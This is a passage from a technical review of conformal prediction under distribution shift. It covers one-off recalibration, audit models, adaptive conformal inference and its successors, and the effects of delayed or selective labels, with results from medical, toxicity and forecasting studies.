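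Theory predicts this result if the 1,000 patches were a random sample of the new images. The result in practice is less certain, because Camelyon17 has only 50 slides from five hospitals, and 1,000 random patches would probably include nearly every new slide. A hospital that labels its first few slides and then applies the threshold to later ones gets less variety from the same number of labels.

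The study also warns that coverage is a poor measure of usefulness when there are only two labels. A predictor can reach 90% coverage by giving only the correct label for 80% of images, both labels for 10% and only the wrong label for 10%. It can also reach 90% by giving both labels for 90% of images and only the wrong label for the rest, and recalibration does not determine which of these the user gets.

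*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* gives little evidence that recalibration helps, because coverage had hardly dropped in the new setting. The study recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested on 1,000 others. Coverage was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% at nominal rates of 95%, 90% and 80%. The old threshold, applied unchanged to all 2,000 images, had already given 94.1%, 89.8% and 79.7%. The differences between the two sets of results are well within sampling noise.

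The published counts also cast doubt on the coverage figures. At a nominal 95%, 54 of the 1,000 sets were empty, and the reported coverage of 94.6% is exactly the share that were not empty. The same match occurs at the other two rates. Either every non-empty set contained the correct cell type, although the classifier was only 94% accurate, or the study counted non-empty sets instead of correct ones.

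### Newer chemicals

Toxicity prediction is a harder test because the compounds used for recalibration are older than those the predictor has to handle. Morger and colleagues' predictors for twelve biological targets had a nominal coverage of 80%, but their measured coverage fell from 81% to 56% on the newest compounds. The team recalibrated the predictors, without retraining the models, on compounds published after the training data but before the newest compounds. They had two such sets, one later than the other, each with about 500 compounds per target. The table averages coverage over the active and inactive classes.

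| Calibration compounds | Coverage | Sets with one label | Single-label sets that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 83% | 65% |
| Earlier update | 73% | 79% | 65% |
| Later update | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Both updates | 77% | 73% | 67% |

Recalibration closed most of the coverage gap. Doubling the sample to about 1,000 compounds raised coverage by only one percentage point, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the remaining shortfall. More likely, it remains because the newest compounds differ from the intermediate ones too.

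The most recent labels were not always the best for recalibration. The later update worked better for the estrogen receptor, where its compounds were also more similar in structure to the newest ones, but the earlier update worked better for the serotonin transporter.

On a company's own compounds, recalibration raised coverage but did not make the predictors useful. For liver toxicity, recalibrating with 90 company compounds raised coverage from 47% to 82%, but the share of prediction sets with a single label fell from 89% to 38%. Only 49% of those single labels were correct, averaged over the two classes, which is no better than chance. For genetic damage, coverage rose from 50% to 74%, and 39% of the single labels were correct. Coverage in that test rose from 0% to 88% for active compounds but fell from 99% to 61% for inactive ones. Morger and colleagues note that the inactive test compounds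 mostly resembled the public training data, while the active ones mostly resembled the company's calibration data.

### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Plain recalibration uses the new labels only to move the threshold. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, from June 2026, also uses them to learn where the old model fails. Its main version works as follows:

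1. Split the labelled target cases at random into two halves.
2. In the first half, record whether the old model's first choice was right. Train a second model, the audit model, to predict this from the input, the old model's confidence and measures such as the distance from familiar cases.
3. For any case, give the old model's first choice the probability r that the audit model predicts, and share the remaining 1 − r among the other classes. With more than two classes, the shares follow the errors in the first half.
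4. Compute APS scores from these new probabilities and set the threshold on the second half.

Suppose the old model gives "tumour" a probability of 0.98 on an image from a new scanner, but the audit model predicts only a 55% chance that this label is correct. The probabilities become 0.55 for "tumour" and 0.45 for the other label, and the prediction set will probably contain both.

Marginal coverage is at least the nominal level no matter how poor the audit model is, because step 4 is ordinary split conformal prediction on cases that neither model has seen. A second version keeps the old model's scores but varies the threshold with r. It guarantees coverage separately for cases above and below chosen values of r, such as 0.5 and 0.7.

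This second guarantee applies to the cases that the audit model classifies as unreliable, which may not be the truly unreliable ones. The paper bounds how much this mismatch can reduce coverage. If 10% of cases are truly unreliable and the audit model misclassifies 5% of all cases, the guaranteed coverage of the truly unreliable cases drops from 90% to 35%.

The main test on natural data again used Camelyon17, with 90% of the target images from the old hospital and 10% from a new one. Overall coverage was between 89% and 91% for every method. The table shows coverage on the least reliable images, with the average set size over all images in brackets. An image counts as least reliable if the old model was right on at most a third of the 50 most similar images in a separate sample.

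| Method | 200 labels | 500 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recalibration | 17.9% (1.03) | 19.7% (1.04) | 24.1% (1.04) |
| Audit, new probabilities | 63.6% (1.07) | 78.8% (1.05) | 89.7% (1.03) |
| Audit, thresholds by r | 74.5% (1.12) | 83.7% (1.09) | 87.9% (1.06) |
| Retrained network | 85.8% (1.39) | 88.8% (1.25) | 91.1% (1.13) |

With 500 labels, plain recalibration missed four out of five of these images but still had 90% marginal coverage, because such images are rare. Judging by the average set sizes, only about 5% of images fell outside the most reliable group. The audit model raised coverage of these rare images fourfold with hardly any increase in average set size. Retraining did even better on the least reliable images but produced many more two-label sets.

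The advantage requires a larger increase in set size when there are more classes. The paper repeated the test on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the photographs at severely reduced contrast. With 500 labels, the first audit version raised coverage of the least reliable images from 44% to 86%, but the average set grew from 1.9 labels to 3.7. The sets for those images averaged 8.2 of the ten labels, so they alerted the user to a problem but ruled out few labels.

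### Pooling old and new labels

Merging a small labelled target sample with a much larger source sample does little to improve coverage on the target. Suppose errors are exponential and twice as large on the target, so the source threshold covers 68% of target cases. Pooling 1,000 source cases with 50 target cases, all weighted equally, raises coverage to only 70%. Giving the two samples equal total weight raises it to 83%. Calibrating on the 50 target cases alone gives 90.2% on average, with the wide spread shown in the earlier table.

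Pooling therefore accepts some bias in exchange for stability, and helps when the bias is smaller than the spread it removes. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, propose a way to reduce the bias. They estimate the class probabilities mainly from the plentiful source data, then set each class's threshold from a weighted mixture of source and target scores. Their method allows the chance of each answer for a given input to differ between the two settings, which ordinary likelihood-ratio weighting does not. Unlike calibration on target labels alone, it still needs a suitable link between source and target to set the weights.

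### Recalibrate or retrain?

The closest comparison is *Assessing the calibration in toxicological in vitro models with conformal prediction*, an earlier study by Morger and colleagues' group. It used Tox21, a set of twelve toxicity tests whose organisers released the compounds in three batches. The study trained its models on about 7,650 compounds from the first batch, had about 254 from the second available for the update, and tested on compounds from the third. The planned miss rate was 20%.

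| Use of new compounds | Misses | Sets with one label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 72% |
| Added to the training data, then retrained | 23% | 71% |
| Replaced the calibration data | 21% | 51% |
| Half of the third batch replaced the calibration data | 18% | 50% |

Recalibration came slightly closer to the planned rate, but retraining produced far more single-label sets. A user who can tolerate a 23% miss rate might prefer the retrained model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to retraining, because the new compounds made up only 3% of the combined data and the calibration cases were still mostly old. The study did not test retraining on some of the new compounds and calibrating on the rest.

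Very small classes also affected these results. One of the twelve tests had only three active compounds in the second batch. At a nominal 80%, the standard formula needs at least four, so with three it adds the "active" label to every set. This helps explain why the recalibrated predictors covered more active compounds than planned in 11 of the 12 tests.

A few dozen labels are usually better used for recalibration than for retraining, since a large model can learn little from so few cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* raises the question of whether larger samples should go to improving the classifier instead. On Camelyon17, adding a single slide from the new hospital to the training data had raised accuracy by 12 points, and better accuracy allows smaller prediction sets. But retraining alone does not restore the coverage guarantee. In the supply-chain study, it recovered at most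 28% of the lost coverage. Anyone who retrains should therefore keep some of the new labels out of training and use them to set the threshold.

### Biased samples and later shifts

The guarantee applies to the population that the labelled sample represents. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are routine and 20% are complicated, but only routine patients get a confirmed diagnosis quickly. A threshold that covers 90% of routine patients might cover 60% of complicated ones, so overall coverage would be 84%. More labels from routine patients would not help. The safest approach is to choose cases for labelling at random and wait for all their diagnoses. If the hospital chose cases with unequal but known probabilities, it can weight each case by the inverse of its selection probability.

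Collecting equal numbers of benign and malignant images causes a similar problem, because a single threshold then reflects the wrong mix of classes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* recommends resampling or weighting the calibration data to match the expected class frequencies, which a hospital may know from past patient records. Using a separate threshold for each class avoids the problem if the cases within each class are a random sample.

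The most useful compounds to label for retraining can be the wrong ones for calibration. Morger and colleagues suggest testing compounds whose prediction sets are empty or contain two labels, because the model can learn most from them. Calibrating only on these compounds would over-represent difficult cases and probably make the prediction sets too large.

A further shift after recalibration can move coverage away from its target again, as happened with the newest toxicity compounds. Labelling another random sample from time to time can help detect this. If coverage is still 90%, there is about a 2% chance that 83 or fewer of 100 independent cases will be covered. If coverage has dropped to 80%, that chance is about 81%.

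## Keeping coverage on a data stream

An electricity operator who forecasts demand for the next half-hour learns the true figure soon afterwards. Every forecast then tests the current threshold, and the operator can react before issuing the next one. The same routine repeats for each case:

1. Read the new input and issue a prediction set.
2. Learn the true value and record a hit or a miss.
3. Adjust the threshold.

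Unlike one-off recalibration, this routine can follow a shift that continues, although the threshold always reacts after the fact.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The best-known rule is adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. ACI keeps a working error rate αₜ, which usually starts at the planned rate α. The threshold for case t is the 1 − αₜ quantile of past scores, so a lower αₜ gives a wider set. After each case,

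αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is the step size.

With nominal coverage of 90% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. Three misses in a row take the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. A negative rate produces an infinite interval, which always covers the outcome, so the next seven intervals are infinite while hits bring the rate back to zero. If the rate rises above 1, the prediction set is empty.

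These extremes are the reason long-run coverage holds for any sequence of data. An infinite set cannot miss, so the rate never falls more than one step below 0. An empty set always misses, so the rate never rises more than one step above 1. Adding up all the updates over T cases gives

αT − number of misses = (final rate − starting rate)/γ.

The right-hand side is bounded, so the share of misses must approach α as T grows. The equation also limits the number of misses beyond αT to (α₁ + γ)/γ, where α₁ is the starting rate. If α₁ is 0.10, there can be at most 3 extra misses with a step size γ of 0.05 and 21 with a step size of 0.005, however long the stream. Gibbs and Candès give a looser bound that covers both too many and too few misses. For 1,000 cases and a step size of 0.005, it guarantees only that coverage is within 18 percentage points of nominal.

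The guarantee allows misses to cluster. If an easy period raises the working error rate to 0.5 and the step size is 0.005, the next stretch of data could contain up to 101 more misses than planned. Long-run coverage would still be correct because earlier hits offset those misses.

### The first tests on real data

Gibbs and Candès first predicted the daily volatility of stocks, using a model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. They compared ACI, using a step size of 0.005, to a method that kept the error rate fixed at 10%. Both methods took their thresholds from the last 1,250 scores, so even the fixed-rate method could adapt somewhat.

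Gibbs and Candès measured coverage over rolling windows of 500 days. ACI's coverage varied around 90% by no more than chance would produce. Coverage with the fixed rate strayed outside that range for long periods, and the fixed rate failed for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in the main plots from a group of 12 because the fixed rate clearly failed on them. The plots therefore exaggerate how often a user would need ACI, although Gibbs and Candès report that ACI also performed well on the other eight stocks.

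ACI's coverage still depended on the choice of score. The main test used each error divided by the predicted volatility. With the raw error as the score, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the typical error size changed too quickly for ACI to track with a step size of 0.005.

Their other test predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 counties in 2020. Coverage with the fixed rate fell whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while coverage with ACI stayed close to 90%. The shift is partly synthetic because the votes were real but the researchers chose their order, sorting the counties by time zone and shuffling them within each one. The plots for both tests show coverage but not interval width, so we can't tell from them how much wider the intervals had to become.

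### Changing the update rule

Most successors to ACI try to avoid infinite sets or the need to choose a step size. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, compared six rules:

- ACI adjusts the working error rate.
- The direct rule moves the threshold itself, up by 0.9 of a step after a miss and down by 0.1 after a hit. Its thresholds stay finite, but the step is now in the units of the score, so a good value for dollars would be wrong for degrees.
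- The scale-free rule, SF-OGD, shrinks the step as past updates accumulate.
- The decaying rule shrinks the step over time.
- PID control, an idea from engineering, also responds to the running total of misses and can add a forecast of the next score.
- Error-quantified conformal inference (ECI), their own rule, also takes account of how far the score was from the threshold. This extra adjustment fades for extreme values, so that one outlier does not dominate.

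The table shows coverage and average width, with the median width in brackets. Prophet is a forecasting model that fits a trend and seasonal patterns, while AR predicts from the last three values. Electricity demand is for New South Wales, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Amazon stock, Prophet | Amazon stock, AR | Electricity, Prophet | Electricity, AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 90.2%, ∞ (47.0) | 89.8%, ∞ (13.8) | 90.1%, ∞ (0.443) | 90.1%, ∞ (0.105) |
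| Direct | 89.6%, 55.2 (30.0) | 89.9%, 19.1 (15.0) | 89.8%, 0.433 (0.435) | 90.0%, 0.133 (0.115) |
| Scale-free | 89.5%, 61.5 (31.8) | 89.9%, 24.4 (21.1) | 89.9%, 0.419 (0.426) | 90.0%, 0.129 (0.116) |
| Decaying | 89.9%, 97.2 (36.2) | 89.7%, 20.2 (14.0) | 90.1%, 0.531 (0.521) | 90.1%, 0.122 (0.099) |
| PID | 89.8%, 52.6 (39.1) | 89.6%, 59.2 (37.9) | 90.1%, 0.207 (0.177) | 90.0%, 0.434 (0.432) |
| ECI | 90.1%, 47.0 (34.8) | 89.5%, 17.1 (12.7) | 90.0%, 0.384 (0.382) | 90.0%, 0.117 (0.098) |

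The rules have nearly the same coverage, partly because Wu and colleagues tried several step sizes for each competing rule and reported the best results. A user who has to choose a step size in advance could get worse results.

ACI's average width is infinite because even one infinite interval makes the average infinite. With AR, its median width was only 7% to 8% above ECI's, which was the narrowest, so its typical interval was not unusually wide. Wu and colleagues also controlled each end of the interval separately, at a 5% miss rate, which leaves less room before the working error rate falls below zero.

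The forecasting model often affected width more than the rule did. With the direct rule, replacing Prophet with AR reduced the average width by 65% on Amazon and 69% on electricity. On electricity, PID's forecast of the next score roughly halved the width with Prophet, because the forecast used prices and demand in neighbouring Victoria and Prophet did not. The same forecast more than tripled the width with AR.

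Wu and colleagues also prove that ECI with a fixed step misses at most once in any ten consecutive cases at a nominal 90%. The proof requires a step more than 20 times the largest possible score. With a step that large, one miss makes the next nine intervals wide enough to cover any possible error, so this setting would be useless in practice.

### Betting instead of choosing a step size

*Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (Podkopaev, Xu and Lee, 2024) removes the step size. Its rule treats the half-width of each interval as a gambler's stake. At nominal 90% coverage, a miss adds nine-tenths of the stake to the gambler's wealth and a hit subtracts one-tenth. The next stake is a fraction of that wealth, and the fraction also rises after a miss and falls after a hit. Wealth compounds, so the half-width can quickly reach the scale of the errors without any tuning.

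On the New South Wales electricity data, the betting method covered 89.1% of values one step ahead, and the direct rule covered 89.9%. The betting method's intervals were about 9% narrower. Five steps ahead, coverage was 88.9% for betting and 89.8% for the direct rule, and both methods' intervals were more than four times as wide as they were one step ahead.

All the methods fell short of their target coverage on the prices of five stocks over five years. Podkopaev and colleagues forecast a week at a time and updated the thresholds only after the week ended. Depending on the day of the week, coverage was 85% to 86% with the direct rule, about 85% with betting and 76% to 80% with the scale-free rule. They attribute the scale-free rule's lower coverage to its shrinking step size, which left it unable to respond when the forecasts became less accurate. Prophet's intervals without any conformal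 correction covered only 59% to 69%.

Each weekday had its own threshold, so five years of prices gave fewer than 250 updates per threshold. Long-run guarantees provide only weak protection over so few updates.

### Revising old errors

ACI normally keeps each past error as it was when the model made the prediction. After a shift, the model may learn the new pattern while the large errors it made before adapting remain in the calibration data. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes a method that recalculates these errors whenever a label arrives. The method updates the model and computes the error it would now make on each recent case if that case were left out of the training data.

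Refitting the model for every case would be slow, but some models allow a shortcut. For kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted combination of past outcomes, a case's left-out error equals its ordinary error divided by 1 − h, where h is the weight of the case's own outcome in its prediction. With a window of 250 cases, an update took 1.4 milliseconds with the shortcut, compared with 2.9 seconds for repeated refitting.

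In a simulation with one abrupt change, ordinary ACI with kernel ridge regression covered 95.5% of values, with an average width of 4.13. Revising the old errors lowered coverage to 90.5% and the average width to 2.89. Running ACI with several step sizes at once and favouring those that had recently worked best barely changed either result. In this test, outdated errors were evidently a bigger problem than the choice of step size.

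Jun and Ohn also tested their method on electricity prices, AIG's stock price around the 2008 crisis and the US community crime data. In their plots, coverage stayed nearly constant with the revised errors, but with the other methods it fell sharply after a shift and then recovered. The shift in the crime data is again a designed one, based on racial make-up. The method depends on the shortcut, so it does not extend easily to large neural networks.

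### Updating the model or the threshold

If outdated errors are a problem, an outdated model should be too. Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, tried to separate the two on four real streams:

- **Electricity:** the transfer of power between New South Wales and Victoria, for 3,444 half-hours from the late morning.
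- **Appliances:** the energy use of appliances in a house, every ten minutes for 24 days.
- **Bicycles:** the daily number of rentals in the Capital Bikeshare system over 2011 and 2012, a total of 731 days.
- **Beijing air:** the hourly concentration of fine particles (PM2.5), for 3,444 hours from January 2010.

They used two linear models that learn from every new case. One weights all past cases equally, while the other gives less weight to older cases, with an effective memory of about 111 cases. They combined these models with three ways of setting the threshold: the ordinary quantile of past errors, a quantile that gives more weight to recent errors, and the direct rule, which they call quantile tracking.

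The benchmark is a weighted form of full conformal prediction. It refits the forgetting model for every candidate value instead of holding out calibration data. The table shows coverage at a nominal level of 90%, with average interval width in brackets.

| Model and threshold | Electricity | Appliances | Bicycles | Beijing air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never forgets, equal weights | 87.0% (0.594) | 92.0% (356) | 74.0% (3,640) | 88.3% (191) |
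| Never forgets, recent errors | 89.1% (0.606) | 90.6% (309) | 83.6% (4,078) | 89.9% (196) |
| Forgets, recent errors | 89.3% (0.509) | 91.1% (286) | 86.2% (3,190) | 90.0% (148) |
| Forgets, tracking | 89.9% (0.515) | 92.9% (364) | 77.3% (2,512) | 89.4% (148) |
| Full conformal benchmark | 89.7% (0.521) | 91.5% (281) | 86.7% (3,192) | 91.5% (148) |

The forgetting model with recent errors came within 1.5 points of the benchmark's coverage on every stream, with intervals of almost the same width. It took less than 0.1 milliseconds per case, while the benchmark took about 5 milliseconds on bicycles and more than 140 on the other streams. Tracking took about 0.01 milliseconds and did not need to store past errors.

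The close match on bicycles is weaker evidence than it looks. To save time, Chrétien and colleagues ran the benchmark only on every twentieth case. Fewer than 600 cases remained after the initial training and calibration, so there were at most 30 evaluations. The 86.7% figure would correspond to 26 hits out of 30, with a standard error of about 6 points.

Chrétien and colleagues conclude that the methods differ because of whether the model forgets old data, not how the threshold is set. This fits the results for interval width. When recent errors set the threshold for both models, the forgetting model's intervals were 16% narrower on electricity, 7% on appliances, 22% on bicycles and 24% on Beijing air.

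The conclusion does not hold for coverage, which on the bicycle stream depended more on how the threshold was set than on forgetting. Giving more weight to recent errors when setting the threshold raised the coverage of the model that never forgets from 74.0% to 83.6%, although it made the intervals 12% wider. Making the model forget as well added only 2.6 points. Among forgetting models, replacing the recent-error quantile with tracking lowered coverage by 8.9 points.

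Tracking probably failed on the bicycle rental data because its step was too small. The step was 1% of the standard deviation of rentals in the training data, so even 100 consecutive misses would have raised the threshold by only 0.9 standard deviations. A larger step might have done better, but the study does not report results for one.

The experiment also doesn't test a forgetting model with equally weighted errors or a never-forgetting model with tracking, so it cannot show whether the threshold matters less once the model forgets. It doesn't test a frozen model either, though many users of large neural networks have one.

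Linear models take little compute to update after every case, and on these streams forgetting could correct for a changing relation between inputs and outcomes. A model that uses recent outcomes as inputs may already follow a trend without forgetting, as AR seems to have done in the stock tests. Forgetting can also make a model with many inputs unstable when its memory is only 111 cases. The study lists 8 inputs for the appliances model in one place and 26 in another, so it is hard to judge how close that model came to being unstable.

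### Coverage over a rolling window

A long-run average can hide a period of frequent misses followed by a period of wide intervals. Particle pollution in Delhi gives a clear example. Vashishtha (2026), in *OmniST*, calibrated forecasts for the city's monitoring stations on the first half of 2023 and tested them on the second half, with these results at a nominal 90%:

| Rule | Whole test | Late period | Average width (µg/m³) |
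|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 75.8% | 49.8% | 95 |
| Quantile of recent errors | 84.0% | 79.9% | 127 |
| ACI | 84.7% | 90.5% | 139 |
| Recent errors with ACI | 89.0% | 96.2% | 170 |

Vashishtha concludes that the combined rule restored the target coverage, but the overall figure of 89.0% averages early under-coverage with late over-coverage. Coverage was 96.2% in the late period, so it must have been at most about 85% earlier on. The rule still did far better than the fixed threshold, which missed half of the late values.

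A predictor can meet its long-run coverage target with useless prediction sets. Podkopaev and colleagues give an extreme example, a predictor that returns an empty set 10% of the time, at random, and the full range of possible values otherwise. Its long-run coverage is exactly 90%.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) proposes a stricter measure. It adds up, over all steps, the absolute difference between the nominal rate and the probability of coverage given everything that has happened so far, so overcoverage and undercoverage don't cancel. For the random predictor, the difference is 90 points one time in ten and 10 points otherwise, an average of 18 points per step.

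This measure requires the true probability of coverage at each step, which is known only in simulations. With real data, the nearest substitute is coverage over a rolling window. Short windows reveal brief failures but are noisy. If misses are independent and true coverage is 90%, coverage over 50 cases has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Among 70 separate windows of 100 cases each, the lowest coverage would average about 82% by chance. A plot of rolling coverage should therefore include a simulated sequence with independent misses for comparison, as the plots by Gibbs and Candès do.

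### Simulated and real drift

The most common simulation has 2,000 cases and two abrupt changes in the relation between four inputs and the outcome. In Chrétien and colleagues' version, the never-forgetting model with equally weighted errors covered 84.4%, and the forgetting model with tracking covered 87.6%. The same methods covered 74.0% and 77.3% on the bicycle data, so the simulation was a poor guide to how much coverage can be lost on real data. On the electricity and Beijing air data, both methods covered 87% or more.

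The same simulation can also fail to test adaptation. Wu and colleagues used it with Prophet, AR and a third model that predicts only from time and past outcomes. The simulation changes how the inputs relate to the outcome, but the outcome's distribution stays the same, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 6. For a model that ignores the inputs, there is therefore no shift. A fixed 90% interval for such data is 8.1 wide, and most of their rules gave average widths between 8.1 and 8.7. All the rules had coverage close to 90%, but this result is not evidence that they can handle a sudden change.

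Before using a simulation to test an adaptive rule, a tester can check that a fixed threshold loses coverage on the simulated data with the chosen model, because otherwise the rule has no loss of coverage to correct.

### When labels arrive late

Forecasts of stock prices and temperatures can soon be checked, but a loan may take years to default. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès listed delayed labels and labels that arrive in large batches as open problems. Most recent work on these problems is theoretical or uses simulations.

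*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies feedback that arrives a fixed number of steps late. With a delay of five, the result of case 1 sets the working error rate for case 6, and the result of case 2 sets it for case 7. The delayed rule is therefore equivalent to five separate, interleaved ACI sequences. Long-run coverage still holds, but each sequence can add its own extra misses. With a step size of 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.10, the limit on total extra misses rises from 3 without a delay to 120 with a delay of 40.

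The relevant delay is the number of cases that pass before the label arrives. A hospital that sees 50 patients a day and learns their outcomes after ten days has a delay of 500 cases.

El Halabi and Brandt propose dividing the feedback delay by the process's memory, the time over which past errors remain informative. Suppose the correlation between errors shrinks by 5% with each step. The memory is about 20 steps, and after a delay of 20 steps the remaining correlation is 0.36. If the correlation shrinks by 1% per step, the same delay leaves 0.82, so late feedback is still useful. In their simulations, with delays of up to 40 steps, this ratio predicted performance well when the errors themselves were correlated. It predicted performance less well when only the size of the errors persisted or when the process switched between regimes.

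Other guarantees weaken when feedback is late or missing. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows a label to arrive up to D rounds late or not at all, and some constants in its bounds grow in proportion to D. Its experiments use only the shortest delay. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a system that can track only a limited number of pending cases. When the system is full, the feedback for any new case is lost.

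There is little evidence from real data on how delayed labels affect coverage. The weekly stock forecasts by Podkopaev and colleagues involved a delay, and their coverage fell 4 to 5 points short even with the direct rule. There was no version that updated daily for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap the delay caused. Their electricity forecasts also received labels in batches of five, and coverage with the direct rule stayed close to 90%. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) includes delayed labels in tests on complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but it mainly compares the losses from the resulting decisions, so it does not isolate the effect of delay on coverage.

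Vashishtha's Delhi forecasts extend up to 30 days ahead, so some errors remain unknown for a month. The description of the online rules does not mention this delay. If the test supplied errors sooner than a real operator would have them, coverage could be lower in practice than in the test.

### When labels are rare or selective

If only one case in 50 gets a label, it takes about 450 cases to get the nine hits that offset a miss. A rapid shift could begin and end in that time. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a system that has to request each label. For delayed labels, the paper suggests running several copies of the method in turn, so each copy also gets only part of the feedback.

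Selective labels are a more serious problem because they can bias the rule's updates. A lender learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. ACI could keep coverage at 90% for approved borrowers while coverage fell for rejected applicants, and the lender would have no labels with which to detect the drop.

Using user complaints as feedback causes a different error. If the system receives only reports of misses and ignores all other cases, the working error rate can only fall, and the prediction sets soon include every answer. If it counts silence as a hit, unreported misses make coverage look too high. When users report half of all misses, ACI will bring the reported miss rate to 10% while the true miss rate is 20%.

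As with one-off recalibration, the remedy is to label a random sample of all cases, regardless of the action taken on them. The rule then updates only on those cases, so it adapts more slowly.
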